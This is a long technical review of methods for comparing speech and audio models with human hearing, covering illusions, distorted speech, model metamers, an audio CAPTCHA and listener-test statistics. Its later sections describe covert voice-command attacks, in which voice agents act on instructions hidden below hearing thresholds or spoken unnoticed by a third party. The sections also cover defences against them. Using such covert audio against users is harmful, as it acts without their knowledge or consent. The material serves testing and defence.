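A model that perceived the illusions would give the illusory answer much more often to the illusions than to the controls. None of these models did. Kim and colleagues recognise that answer bias explains part of the susceptibility of MuLLaMa and Audio Flamingo 3, but they describe the models that gave physically correct answers as detecting what is in the signal. The figures fit a simpler explanation, that each model either tends to answer yes or tends to answer no to such questions, for illusions and controls alike.

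The seven illusions that involve knowledge are not much better evidence. The same difference is 24 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 19 for Audio Flamingo 3, but 35 for the program that always gives the same answer. The published scores also average each group of illusions, so they do not show how any model did on the continuity illusion or phonemic restoration.

The wording of the question also had a large effect. Refining the prompts lowered Qwen2-Audio's average susceptibility from −0.297 to −0.896, a bigger change than most of the differences between models. On the acoustic illusions, it now gave the physically correct answer every time and got every control right. This may not reflect accurate hearing, because always giving the non-illusory answer would get 89% of those controls right. On the other seven illusions, its accuracy on the controls fell from 64% to 38%.

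A tester should therefore ask each question in several ways and reverse the meaning of "yes" in half of them. "Is the word complete?" and "Is part of the word missing?" should get opposite answers. If a model answers yes to both, its answers reflect the wording. The tester should report the results for each illusion next to those for its controls and include the range across wordings.

Phonemic restoration can also be tested objectively. Arthur Samuel compared words in which noise replaced a speech sound with words in which noise was added to the sound. The more completely people restore the missing sound, the harder it is for them to tell the two apart. A model might fail to tell them apart only because it is bad at detecting quiet sounds in noise, so the test also needs a control in which the same speech sound and noise occur outside a word.

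### Is it good to hear an illusion?

Suppose someone tells a phone to "call Bill", and a cough covers the "B". The remaining "ill" could be the end of Bill, Jill or Will. A person expecting to hear about Bill might hear "Bill" clearly and not notice that a sound was missing.

When noise covers the "B" in "Bill", a scientific model of hearing should do what people do. A phone can save time by filling in the "B" if only one name in the owner's contacts fits, but if three names fit, it should ask before calling Bill. Software that produces a transcript for a court should mark the sound as covered, however obvious the name seems. Many other illusions, such as the missing fundamental, don't matter to either kind of user.

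Kim and colleagues likewise say that the right level of susceptibility depends on the application, and suggest that low susceptibility may be better in safety-critical work. For restored words, though, a developer can make a recogniser both fill in the gap and report it. People usually cannot do both, because they do not notice that anything is missing. A recogniser could write "Bill" and mark the first sound as uncertain, so that the phone could prompt the user to confirm the name before dialling.

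## Testing distorted speech that people still understand

Besides adding noise or competing talkers to a recording, hearing scientists alter the speech itself, removing or rearranging parts of it until people stop understanding. The point where they fail shows which parts of the signal people need, and a tester can check whether a model needs the same parts.

### How the distortions are made

Sine-wave speech replaces a whole voice with three or four pure tones that follow the frequency and loudness of its formants. Formants are frequencies that the vocal tract strengthens, and they move as a talker goes from one speech sound to the next. Listeners who don't know what they are hearing typically report whistles or "science-fiction" sounds, according to Zhu (2024). People can understand the words once they know to listen for speech, so the movement of the formants carries much of the information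 they need.

Noise-vocoded speech keeps only the rise and fall in level within a few frequency bands. Gransier, Peeters and Wouters (2023), in *The importance of temporal-fine structure to perceive time-compressed speech*, give a typical recipe:

1. Split the speech into 8 or 16 bands between about 190 and 7,900 Hz.
2. Measure the envelope of each band, leaving out fluctuations faster than 200 Hz.
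3. Split steady noise into the same bands and give each one the envelope of the matching speech band.
4. Set each band to its original level and add them together.

Vocoded speech sounds like a harsh whisper. It imitates what a person hears through a cochlear implant, which stimulates the hearing nerve through a small number of electrodes. In quiet, people understand vocoded speech almost perfectly with only a few frequency bands, so they can do without pitch and fine spectral detail. They need that detail much more when someone else is talking at the same time.

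A program makes locally reversed speech by cutting a recording into short segments of equal length and reversing each one, while keeping the segments in their original order. *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel, 2023) reports that people understand this speech perfectly when the segments last 5 to 50 milliseconds, and still catch some words when they are longer than 100 milliseconds. Reversing a segment keeps its average mix of frequencies but changes the order of sounds within it, so people evidently don't need the exact order within 50 milliseconds to understand speech.

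Interrupted speech has silence in place of some segments, often half of them. People understand it well when the segments last 10 to 100 milliseconds, because they still hear part of every word, but one-second gaps remove whole words. A tester can also fill the gaps with noise, which helps people restore missing sounds, as when listeners hear "legislatures" intact although a cough has replaced one of its sounds.

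The last distortion compresses speech in time, speeding it up without raising its pitch. *Behavioral evidence for the role of cortical θ oscillations* (Ghitza, 2014) reports that people understand moderately compressed speech without error, but their scores fall sharply once it is more than three times faster than normal. "Repackaging" cuts the compressed speech into pieces and puts silence between them, which makes the words much easier to understand even though the silence contains no information about them. At three times normal speed, for example, a 250-millisecond piece shrinks to 83 milliseconds, and 167 milliseconds of silence restores the original timing.

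Gransier and colleagues measured this benefit in 14 young adults. They compressed Dutch sentences to a sixth of their length, which gave a rate of 15.6 syllables per second, and the listeners got 41.9% of the key words right. Adding 100 milliseconds of silence after each syllable slowed the rate to 6.1 syllables per second and raised scores by 23 percentage points on average. With vocoded speech, the gain was 16 points with 16 bands and 5 points with 8 bands, so the extra time helps less when the syllables themselves are hard to recognise. Individual scores on the fast speech without silences ranged from 12.5% to 84.4%.

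### Seven distortions, four networks

Adolfi and colleagues noticed that these classic experiments all cut speech into pieces of a chosen size in time or frequency, change each piece and rejoin them. They wrote software that does this for any distortion and piece size, and used it to test four recognisers at many more settings than the original experiments covered.

The recognisers were Deepspeech, a recurrent network; Silero, a convolutional network; and two networks that combine convolutional layers with a transformer, Fairseq-S2T and wav2vec 2.0. Only wav2vec 2.0 works directly on the waveform. The researchers used versions trained on LibriSpeech, the collection of audiobook readings, and tested them on LibriSpeech recordings that were not in the training data. All four got roughly 80% of the words right in undistorted speech.

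| Distortion | What people do | What the networks did |
|---|---|---|
| Samples shuffled within short segments | Decline steeply as segments lengthen | Same pattern; speech unrecognisable at about 2 ms |
| Segments reversed | Cope up to about 50 ms, then decline | Same pattern |
| Speech sped up or slowed down | Decline both ways, faster when sped up | Same pattern |
| "Mosaic" speech, averaged over blocks of time and frequency | Do better than with reversed segments of equal length | Same pattern |
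| "Chimaeras", with noise replacing either the envelopes or the fine structure | Do better with more bands if the envelopes come from speech, worse if the fine structure does | Same pattern |
| Segments silenced or covered with noise | Cope well at intermediate lengths | Differed from one another; wav2vec 2.0 came closest to people |
| Compressed speech with silence inserted | Recover | All got steadily worse |

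The researchers compared the shapes of the curves by eye, looking for the human shape at every setting, because a single score for fit can hide large differences in behaviour. Checking every setting gave a human-like curve many chances to appear, so matches were fairly easy to obtain. The failure on repackaged speech is more convincing, because the networks showed no recovery at any compression factor, segment length or amount of silence.

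The matches also have a simple explanation, which Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge. If speech concentrates its information at certain time scales, destroying the information at those scales will hurt any competent system, however it works. People and models can also produce similar curves but differ in how much a distortion affects them. In *AIx Speed* (2024), a small comparison with 15 sentences, people and a recogniser based on wav2vec 2.0 both got worse as speech sped up, but slowing it down hurt people much less than it hurt the recogniser.

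One theory of why silences help people understand compressed speech is that brain rhythms of roughly 4 to 10 cycles per second divide speech into syllables, and the silences bring the speech back into that range. But *Neuro-oscillatory models of cortical speech processing* (2025), a review, notes that the best-known model of this kind was never implemented and tested on real speech. The silences might instead restore the sudden rises in loudness that mark syllables, or give the brain time to finish processing one syllable before the next arrives.

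If the last explanation is right, most recognisers shouldn't benefit from the added silence, since they can process a recorded clip as a whole and don't run out of time. That would explain why the silence didn't help the networks, but not why it made them worse. The speech they were trained on probably seldom had silence in the middle of words. A tester could check whether the silences themselves cause errors by inserting the same ones into speech at normal speed.

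Adolfi and colleagues conclude that more training or larger networks would not produce the recovery, and that networks probably need a different architecture, perhaps with built-in rhythms. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they did not train any network on repackaged speech or compare a small network with a larger version of itself.

### Have newer recognisers caught up?

The four networks are old, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published results from the repackaging test on a recent speech recogniser or an audio language model. Researchers have repeated some of the other tests on OpenAI's Whisper.

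Sinha and Azadpour (2023), in *Employing Deep Learning Model to Evaluate Speech Information in Acoustic Simulations*, tested a large version of Whisper on vocoded speech in more than 900 conditions. They estimate that testing a human listener in all of them would take over 2,000 hours. In quiet, Whisper recognised about 25% of sentences with four frequency bands and more than 90% with six. When they copied the sentences and processing of two published listening experiments, Whisper's scores rose with the number of bands and the signal-to-noise ratio much as people's did, but were slightly lower than people's when there were few bands or the noise was loud. They suggest that the listeners had an advantage in these conditions because they expected distorted speech and got used to it during the session.

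In *Incorporating Talker Identity Aids With Improving Speech Recognition in Adversarial Environments*, Alavilli, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) tested a much smaller Whisper model but no human listeners. Its character error rate reached almost 200% on speech vocoded with very few bands. The researchers' own model, which also received information about the talker's voice, stayed below 100% and did better on sine-wave speech too. However, a recogniser that writes nothing has an error rate of exactly 100%, so the improvement on the hardest vocoded speech may largely consist of fewer invented characters.

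### The sine-wave CAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. Many sites offer an audio version for people who cannot see the visual one. In *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models*, Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested seven audio CAPTCHAs with 30 puzzles each. Three audio language models solved 41.7% on average. Two OpenAI speech recognisers, with GPT-4o answering from their transcripts, solved 50.0%. People solved 61.9% on the first try.

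The 61.9% figure understates how well individuals did. About three people tried each puzzle, and the researchers recorded only the worst result, so the figure is the share of puzzles that everyone solved on the first try. With three people per puzzle, the average individual success rate could be between 62% and 87%, depending on how often more than one person failed the same puzzle. Google's puzzles still clearly fail, because the best model solved 97% of them, while people's first-try success rate was at most 74%.

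Ding and colleagues then built a CAPTCHA from sine-wave speech. The user hears a clean recording, then chooses from a small set of sine-wave clips the one with the same words. All 63 participants, 36 of whom had visual impairments, solved every sine-wave puzzle on the first try, while the models solved none.

Several features of the test weaken the researchers' conclusion that this result reflects a gap between human and machine perception. People needed the clean recording to solve the puzzles. Without it, at least one participant needed more than three tries on 29 of the 30 puzzles, and participants solved none reliably within two. They were therefore matching a sentence they had just heard, which is much easier than recognising a new one. Similarly, Lepori and Firestone found that people could not transcribe certain sounds but could often identify them when given two choices.

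Listeners may be able to match clips without recognising words. Sine-wave speech keeps the rhythm of the original, so a listener could pick the clip whose loudness rises and falls at the same moments. A short program might do the same, but Ding and colleagues tried only a cruder one, which compared average levels. That program solved every puzzle until they added a step that randomly lowers the sampling rate of each clip.

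The models' scores are also suspiciously low. Someone guessing among four clips would solve seven or eight of 30 puzzles, yet all ten combinations of model and prompt scored zero. Some puzzles may have had more than one correct clip, which would make lucky guesses rarer, but 300 attempts without a correct answer suggest that something other than poor hearing contributed. The models may have refused to choose or answered in the wrong form, and publishing their raw answers would show which.

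Finally, the researchers tested few models, and some were old. Two of the three audio language models date from 2023 and 2024. Nobody trained a solver on sine-wave speech, which the researchers list as a limitation. An attacker could easily train one, because a program can convert any transcribed recording into sine-wave speech. The result is therefore weak evidence that models lack an ability that people have.

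### Sounds that only a network recognises

Distorted speech tests whether a model tolerates the changes that people tolerate. The same question can be asked from the other side, by finding changes that make no difference to a model and checking whether people tolerate them too. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, did this with "model metamers", sounds that differ physically but produce nearly the same activity at some stage of a network. They made each one in four steps:

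1. Play a recorded word to the network and store the activity at one stage.
2. Start again with white noise and measure how far its activity at that stage is from the stored activity.
3. Change the noise slightly in the direction that reduces the difference, leaving the network itself unchanged.
4. Repeat until the activity matches far better than it would for two unrelated recordings and the network reports the original word.

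In a network that passes information only forwards, two sounds that produce the same activity at one stage also produce the same activity at every later stage. If the network discards only information that people also ignore, people should recognise the same word in both sounds.

Twenty listeners heard two-second metamers from two networks trained to recognise words, and chose the word in the middle of each clip from a list of 793. They recognised far fewer words when the metamers came from late stages of the networks, although the networks recognised these words as well as those in the original recordings. Both networks had therefore learned to treat many sounds as equivalent even though people hear them as completely different.

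Other networks usually failed on the metamers that people failed on. This suggests that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network, and that the task does not require ignoring it. Testers can therefore screen metamers with a second model before paying listeners. In the wider study, which included image networks, changes to training or architecture made metamers easier for people to recognise but never as easy as natural images or sounds.

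Metamers are a demanding test for a scientific model of hearing, but they reveal little about everyday errors because a speech recogniser will almost never receive one by chance. Making them also requires access to a network's internal activity, so they can't be made for models available only through a company's service. Deliberately hidden commands are a separate problem because someone chooses the model's input.

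### Choosing how strongly to distort

A distortion is only informative at strengths where people's scores are known and neither perfect nor zero everywhere. Published curves give a starting range, such as 4 to 16 bands for vocoded speech or 25 to 150 milliseconds for reversed segments. The tester can then proceed as follows:

1. Run a pilot with about ten listeners at six or seven strengths, using new sentences each time and telling listeners that they will hear distorted speech.
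2. Fit a curve and choose the strengths at which people get about 95%, 75%, 50% and 25% of the words right.
3. Add undistorted speech, and speech that has gone through the same software with almost no distortion, to catch damage from the processing itself.
4. Give new listeners and the model the same files and the same information about them.

The 95% level matters most for a product, because a model that fails there fails on speech people find easy. The middle levels are better for comparing the shapes of the two curves.

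Repackaging needs a different choice of speed because it measures how much understanding returns when silence is added. People already understand speech at twice normal speed, so they have nothing to recover, and a model that gets no words right at six times normal speed may do too badly to show a benefit. The tester should first find the speed at which people get about half the words right and the speed at which the model does, then add silence. Gransier and colleagues chose the speed for their listeners this way.

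### Lack of exposure or lack of ability

A model may fail on sine-wave speech because its training data included none, or because it cannot use the information that remains in the signal. People also understand some distorted speech poorly at first, and Sinha and Azadpour cite evidence that even passive listening to vocoded speech improves their scores. A fair test therefore gives both people and the model a little practice. For an audio language model, this can be done by including examples in the prompt.

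*In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation* (2025) gave a speech language model recordings with transcripts before it transcribed a new one. Four to six examples from the same speaker lowered the word error rate by about 20% of its starting value. The benefit levelled off after six to ten examples, much as it does for people hearing an unfamiliar accent. The study covered speakers and accents, so it is still unclear whether the method works for distortions.

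To apply it, the tester measures scores on distorted sentences, presents ten others with their transcripts, and then measures again with new sentences. A control group of listeners and a separate run of the model get ten undistorted examples instead, because some of the gain may come from understanding the task. The examples and test sentences should also come from different talkers, or the gain may come from learning a voice. The benefit of practice, as a share of what the distortion cost, is

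recovery = (score after − score before) ÷ (undistorted score − score before).

If practice barely improves a model's performance, the tester can train a copy of it on several hours of distorted speech. These invented scores are percentages of words recognized correctly.

| | Undistorted | Before practice | After ten examples | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 98 | 40 | 69 | – |
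| Model A | 96 | 16 | 56 | – |
| Model B | 96 | 16 | 18 | 88 |
| Model C | 96 | 16 | 17 | 19 |

The listeners and Model A both have a recovery of 0.5, so Model A mainly lacked exposure to the distorted speech, although it still scores lower than the listeners. Model B also lacked exposure, but it cannot make up for this with only a few examples. Model C may be unable to learn to understand the distorted speech, perhaps because its encoder discards the speech information that survives the distortion. Its result is less conclusive than Model B's because a better training method might still work.

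The wording of the prompt also affects the results, as it did in the illusion benchmark by Kim and colleagues. A model told only to transcribe a recording may describe sine-wave speech as whistling, as would a person who hadn't been told it was speech.

People may not need practice to benefit from repackaging. Gransier and colleagues tested each listener twice and found no reliable improvement the second time. A recogniser whose accuracy recovered only after hours of training on repackaged speech would suit a developer who needs to handle such recordings, but it would be a poor model of how people understand them.

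## Testing for sounds that a model acts on and people miss

Suppose a woman asks a voice assistant for a recipe while a podcast plays in the next room. The assistant reads out the recipe but also starts a ten-minute timer, because a guest on the podcast asked for one. The woman didn't notice the request. Perhaps she couldn't hear it from where she stood, or heard a voice but couldn't make out the words, or could have understood it but was thinking about the recipe.

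A tester can tell these causes apart by playing the same sound to people who are listening for it and to people who are busy with something else.

| Why people miss the sound | Attentive listeners notice it | Attentive listeners can repeat the words | Busy listeners notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| They cannot hear it | No | No | No |
| They cannot understand it | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| They are attending elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Often not |

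*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that current voice agents act on speech from third parties that users often do not notice. The low selectivity of many models makes this more likely, since a model that takes in speech from every talker also takes in their requests.

### Sounds people cannot hear

The absolute threshold of hearing is the level of the quietest pure tone a person can hear in silence. It varies with frequency, and at high frequencies it depends heavily on age. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2021), in *Extended high-frequency audiometry in healthy adults with different age groups*, tested 162 healthy people with normal hearing at low frequencies. The table shows the percentage of ears that responded to tones at three high frequencies.

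| Age | 14 kHz | 16 kHz | 20 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | 100 | 100 | 52.2 |
| 31–40 | 96.0 | 64.0 | 8.0 |
| 41–50 | 79.5 | 38.6 | 2.3 |
| 51–60 | 59.0 | 30.8 | 0 |
| 61–70 | 45.2 | 16.1 | 0 |

The ears that responded also differed in sensitivity. At 16 kHz, the median threshold was 25 dB for people in their twenties and 50 dB for people in their thirties. The study excluded smokers and anyone with a history of noise exposure, so other people of the same age may hear less. A tester therefore needs young listeners with good hearing to show that nobody can hear a sound, but listeners of the users' ages to find out whether a product's users can hear it.

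Other sounds raise the hearing threshold. *Hearing as adaptive cascaded envelope interpolation* describes a classic experiment in which the experimenter plays a tone in a band of noise and makes the noise louder until the listener can no longer detect the tone. Noise close to the tone in frequency masks it most, and the range of frequencies that contribute most is wider for higher tones. The masking threshold is the level that an added sound must exceed at each frequency for people to hear it over other sounds.

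For example, music might raise the hearing threshold around 1 kHz to 42 dB. People would then not hear a 38 dB component added near that frequency, though they would hear it easily if the music paused. The component is still in the recording, so a model may respond to it.

Testers can use software to estimate masking thresholds and screen out sounds that people would obviously hear. But these estimates assume an average ear and a known playback volume, so only a test with listeners can establish that a sound is inaudible.

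### Sounds people hear but cannot understand

A person may hear a sound clearly and recognise it as a voice but be unable to repeat any words. The speech may be too distorted or too quiet relative to the noise, or in a language the person does not know. The speech reception threshold measures how much noise a listener can tolerate while trying to understand speech, so it overestimates what a busy person will catch.

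People who cannot transcribe a sound may still pick the right answer from two options, as Lepori and Firestone's listeners did. A tester should therefore first ask listeners what words they heard, because their free answers are closer to what a user would realise unaided. Offering a choice afterwards shows whether they understood any of the meaning.

The people who prepared the recordings should not judge them. As with sine-wave speech, people understand more when they know what to listen for, and someone who already knows the sentence has an even greater advantage.

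### Speech people could understand but do not notice

In 1959 the psychologist Neville Moray extended Cherry's shadowing task by putting listeners' own names into the message they were ignoring, and about a third noticed. *Attention in Dichotic Listening*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists a 2021 replication by Röer and Cowan as successful. According to the replication's title, unexpected words did not capture attention as names did. A busy user may therefore miss an instruction even if it is out of place.

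In *Acute alcohol intoxication and the cocktail party problem* (Harvey and Beaman, 2021), 81 people spent five and a half minutes repeating words that a woman spoke in one ear while a man's voice played in the other. The man said the listener's first name once and, as a control, the previous participant's name. Some listeners had drunk enough vodka to put them around the legal driving limit in England, but this made them neither more nor less likely to notice their own name.

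It is not clear who is likely to notice their own name. An earlier study by Conway and colleagues found that 65% of people with a low working-memory span noticed it, compared with 20% of those with a high span. Harvey and Beaman found no such difference.

Names are short, so a listener could miss one in a brief lapse of attention. In *Gorillas we have missed*, Dalton and Fraenkel tested a much longer message. They used a dummy head with a microphone in each ear to record a 69-second scene of two women and two men preparing for a party. Partway through, another man walked through the room repeating "I'm a gorilla" for 19 seconds. Listeners followed either the women's conversation or the men's, then said whether they had heard anything unusual and whether they had heard anyone besides the four people. Finally, they heard the scene again, this time listening for anything unusual.

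The extra man passed through the men's side of the scene in the first experiment and the women's side in the second. Each row of the table covers 20 listeners.

| Side he passed on | Conversation followed | Reported the gorilla | Noticed only an extra voice | Noticed only on the second hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's | Women's | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Men's | Men's | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| Women's | Women's | 9 | 0 | 11 |
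| Women's | Men's | 13 | 2 | 5 |

Of those who followed the women, 70% failed to report the gorilla in the first experiment. In the second, 55% failed to report him, although he walked through the conversation they were listening to. They could have heard him, because they noticed him when they listened again. Dalton and Fraenkel excluded one person from the first experiment and six from the second who still missed him on the second hearing. Without that check, they would have counted these people as inattentive when the message may have been hard for them to hear.

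### What the brain keeps of ignored speech

Brain recordings suggest that people process the sound of ignored speech more fully than its words. In *Attention Differentially Affects Acoustic and Phonetic Feature Encoding in a Multispeaker Environment*, Teoh, Ahmed and Lalor (2022) played 14 people two Sherlock Holmes stories at once, one from each side, and recorded electrical activity from the scalp. They then predicted the recordings from each story's acoustics and its phonetic features, which describe how a talker makes each speech sound. Adding phonetic features to the acoustics improved the prediction for the story people were following but not for the one they were ignoring. Including sudden rises in the sound's energy improved the prediction for both stories.

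The participants correctly answered 73.2% of the questions about the story they followed and 27.2% of those about the other story, where guessing would give 25%. Kankanala and colleagues' listeners scored 59% on the Hindi story they were told to ignore. The two voices in that study were not on opposite sides, which probably made the Hindi story harder to ignore.

Failing to find phonetic processing in scalp recordings does not prove that none occurred. *Linguistic processing of task-irrelevant speech at a cocktail party* points out that ignored speech disrupts a task more when it is intelligible than when it is distorted beyond recognition or in a foreign language, so listeners must process some of its linguistic content. In *Attentional Engagement with Target and Distractor Streams Predicts Speech Comprehension*, 43 young adults understood the target talker less well when their brain activity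 followed the ignored talker's words more closely.

For a tester, whether the user could have stopped the device in time matters more than whether the user's brain responded to the instruction. A brain response doesn't help a user who is unaware of the instruction, so the listener test has to measure what people can report.

### Running the listener test

The test compares trials that contain the added sound with otherwise identical trials without it. Neither the listener nor the person running the session should know which trials contain the sound.

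1. Recruit people who have never heard the recordings, and test their hearing. Record their ages and first languages.
2. Give them a realistic main task, such as planning a journey with a voice assistant, and check their answers to make sure they are doing it.
3. Assign half the listeners at random to a trial with the added sound and half to one without it.
4. Ask immediately afterwards what they remember, then whether they heard anything unusual, then whether they heard another voice and what it said.
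5. Ask whether anything made them think that someone else had given the device an instruction.
6. Play the added sound to everyone again and ask them to listen for it, to find out whether they can hear and understand it with full attention.

The volunteers' main task should require thought, because someone who sits in silence waiting for something to happen will notice far more than someone who is cooking. *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness* found that people missed more sounds when they had to do mental calculations, but not when they just had more to perceive.

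The order of the questions matters because a specific question can prompt a false memory or a guess. *Data from three experiments on auditory attention and distraction* (Alikadic and Röer, 2026) describes a current version of the own-name test. In it, people write down everything they remember from the ignored message before the experimenter asks about their own name and another participant's.

Steps 4 and 5 produce separate scores for noticing, understanding and suspecting. A listener who says "there was a voice, maybe the radio" has noticed the sound. One who says "someone asked for a timer" has understood it, but may assume the request came from a television and had nothing to do with the phone. Only a listener who suspects that the phone received the request has a reason to check what it did.

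The first trial is the most valuable, because after the questions people know what to listen for. Later trials are still useful, but they measure how well people detect the sound when they are listening for it. In Liu and colleagues' blind study, 20 volunteers completed 30 trials each, and the researchers scored awareness and comprehension separately. The 600 judgments come from only 20 people, all aged 20 to 40 and from the researchers' own laboratory, so they are weak evidence of how an ordinary group of users would do.

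A study that includes people with hearing loss needs to put them in a separate group, because an average over all listeners might not describe either group. *Multi-talker speech comprehension at different temporal scales* reports that the acoustics of attended speech predicted brain activity better than those of ignored speech in people with normal hearing, but it found no such difference in people with impaired hearing.

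### What the counts can show

Suppose 60% of listeners report another voice when the sound is present. That sounds like easy detection, but if 40% also report one when it is absent, most of the reports may be guesses. The measure d′, which corrects for a readiness to say yes, gives

d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.40) = 0.253 − (−0.253) ≈ 0.51.

A d′ of 0 means people cannot tell the two kinds of trial apart. If only 5% had reported a voice on the trials without one, d′ would be about 1.9. With 20 listeners in each condition, the 95% interval around 0.51 runs from about −0.3 to 1.3, so the test would not show that people can detect the sound.

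Small samples can also make a sound seem more covert than it is. If a proportion p of all users would notice it, the chance that none of 20 listeners does is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

If none of 20 listeners notices a sound, as many as one user in seven might still notice it. The tester needs 59 listeners with no detections to lower that limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

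### Scoring people and the model together

To score a person and the model together, the tester needs to know what each did on the same trial. The instruction should be harmless, such as starting a timer. It should also be unrelated to the main task, so that the agent is unlikely to carry it out for another reason. The agent should run in a test account with no contacts, payment details or connected devices.

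These invented results come from 100 listeners who each did one trial with the added sound.

| Listener | Agent started the timer | Agent did not |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed nothing | 20 | 40 |
| Heard a voice but not the words | 12 | 5 |
| Understood the words but suspected nothing | 8 | 3 |
| Suspected that the device had received an instruction | 10 | 2 |

The agent acted in 50% of trials, and 60% of listeners noticed nothing. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that the agent acted without the listener noticing in 30% of trials, but the actual figure was 20%. The estimate is too high because the agent acted more often in trials where people noticed something, perhaps because the sound was clearer in those trials. Researchers cannot detect this relationship if they test the agent in one experiment and listeners in another.

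The agent acted without arousing suspicion in 40 trials, and in half of them the listener noticed nothing. Both figures are worth reporting, along with the results of the replay with full attention, which show how many of the 60 people who noticed nothing could have heard the sound.

The control uses the same requests and background without the added sound. If the agent starts a timer in 2 of 100 control trials, the added sound accounts for about 48 of the 50 timers. A second control uses the instruction spoken clearly and alone to test whether the agent can follow it at all. If the agent can't, its failure to act on the added sound is not evidence that it resists such sounds.

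### Defences that use human hearing as the yardstick

One defence removes whatever people cannot hear before the sound reaches the recogniser. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, limited a recogniser's input to frequencies between 200 and 7,000 Hz and deleted components below the estimated hearing thresholds. Hidden sounds that had fooled the unprotected recogniser no longer worked. The researchers then designed new attacks that took the defence into account. These could still fool the recogniser, but only with sounds that people clearly perceived in an online hearing test.

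*Dompteur* is an early result for an older kind of recogniser, and it addresses only sounds people cannot hear. Its filter would leave the extra man's voice in Dalton and Fraenkel's experiment unchanged. The researchers tried several filter strengths, and stronger settings are likely to delete faint parts of the user's speech too. The right threshold also depends on the user. At 6 kHz, well inside the range the filter keeps, Wang and colleagues measured a median hearing threshold of 10 dB for people in their twenties and 45 dB for people in their sixties, so a filter set for young listeners would let through sounds that many older users cannot hear.

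Another approach is to separate the voices and check that the instruction comes from the user. A program by Liu and colleagues splits the recording into a main voice and a remainder, and blocks the request if the remainder contains meaningful speech from someone else. It detected up to 96% of added instructions. They also tested it on 200 harmless requests in each of six places.

| Background | False alarms out of 200 | Rate (%) |
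|---|---|---|
| Station | 0 | 0 |
| Street traffic | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bus | 2 | 1.0 |
| Park | 3 | 1.5 |
| Cafeteria | 28 | 14.0 |
| Office meeting | 70 | 35.0 |

The program has no stored sample of the user's voice, so it cannot tell a colleague's conversation from an unwanted instruction. Suppose one request in a thousand comes with an added instruction, and the program catches 96% of those. A thousand requests would then produce about one real alarm, along with about 140 false alarms in the cafeteria or about five in street traffic. Users might tolerate the rate in street traffic.

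Checking the voice against a stored sample could reduce these false alarms, but some audio language models cannot do this themselves. *VoxPrivacy* (2026) gave models pairs of clips and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. Qwen2.5-Omni and Baichuan-Omni-1.5 were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Telling such a model to obey only its owner's voice offers no protection, so the developer has to add a separate speaker-verification program.

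Even perfect verification would not establish whether a system should act on an instruction. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes recognising a speaker from establishing that the speaker may give a particular instruction. A home assistant might correctly recognise a child's voice and still need to refuse a purchase. The owner may also be talking to someone else. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), another survey, describes methods for detecting whether speech is addressed to the device, whether a planned action serves the user's request and whether a voice is genuine. It finds little work that combines them.

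The simplest defence is for the assistant to ask, "Did you ask me to start a timer?" This works whether the user could not hear the instruction, could not understand it or was attending elsewhere, because the user hears the planned action stated clearly when they are likely to be listening. A false alarm also causes a short interruption instead of a refused request. But at the meeting's false-alarm rate, someone who made 40 requests a day would answer 14 unnecessary questions, and might start saying yes without listening. It therefore makes sense to ask only before actions that could cause harm or are hard to undo, such as payments and messages, and to start timers without asking.

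### Protective uses of the same gap

The differences between human and machine hearing can also help protect people who publish recordings of their voice from having it cloned. *E2E-VGuard* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a small change to such recordings, mostly below the masking threshold of the speech. Listeners should hear practically the same voice, while a speech synthesiser trained on the recordings learns the wrong voice and pronunciation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested it on 16 open-source synthesisers and three commercial services.

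In *Phoneme-Based Proactive Anti-Eavesdropping with Controlled Recording Privilege*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2024) built a device that protects conversations from hidden microphones by adding interference that microphones record but people in the room cannot hear. Earlier jammers relied on energetic masking, which takes a lot of power and leaves noise that software can often remove. This device uses speech-like interference to produce informational masking, which makes the real words hard to pick out for both recognisers and people who play back the recording. Recognition accuracy fell below 50% for every recogniser tested. Users who keep a record of the interference can recover their own recordings, but they cannot make a phone call while the device is on because it jams every microphone nearby.

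Both inventions need the same listener tests as a harmful sound, including tests with young listeners and trials without the added sound. For the protected voice recordings, it is fairer to test people who are paying full attention, because people who play a recording usually mean to listen to it.

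## Finding where in the model a failure arises

When a model reports the wrong talker's words, the fault could be almost anywhere. The recording software may have removed the right voice, the encoder may have dropped the difference between the voices, or the language model may have ignored the part of the question that said whom to follow. A tester can narrow this down in four steps:

1. Check the input. Save the samples that reach the encoder, listen to them, and repeat the test with all optional processing switched off.
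2. Test the encoder. Train a simple classifier to predict the right answer from the encoder's output, leaving the encoder itself unchanged.
3. Test the language model without sound. Give it a perfect transcript that names the talkers and spells out any other cue the question depends on, such as "(angrily)".
4. Return to the audio and vary the instruction, because wording alone can change a model's answers.

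The entropy of the model's output cannot replace these steps, since a model can be confidently wrong whichever part is at fault.

Input faults are the easiest to find. Averaging two channels can cancel a voice, and a low sampling rate removes high frequencies. Automatic level control can turn up the background in a talker's pauses, and if it sets every clip to the same level, no model can tell which of two clips was louder. Noise suppression may treat a quiet target as noise. Software may also truncate long recordings. In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) played 33.5-second recordings of six speakers to models whose encoders take in 30 seconds, so the models received only about 1.5 of the sixth speaker's five seconds. In a similar test with pictures, cropping a strip of six panels to its centre lowered accuracy from 37% to 14%, slightly below chance.

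The transcript test identifies failures that are not caused by mishearing. Billa found that when Ultravox and its matched cascade both assigned a news story to the wrong topic, the transcript was correct 81% of the time. A better encoder would not have helped with the correctly transcribed stories. By contrast, when the task was to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, 66% of the shared errors involved a faulty transcript.

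### A wrong answer with three causes

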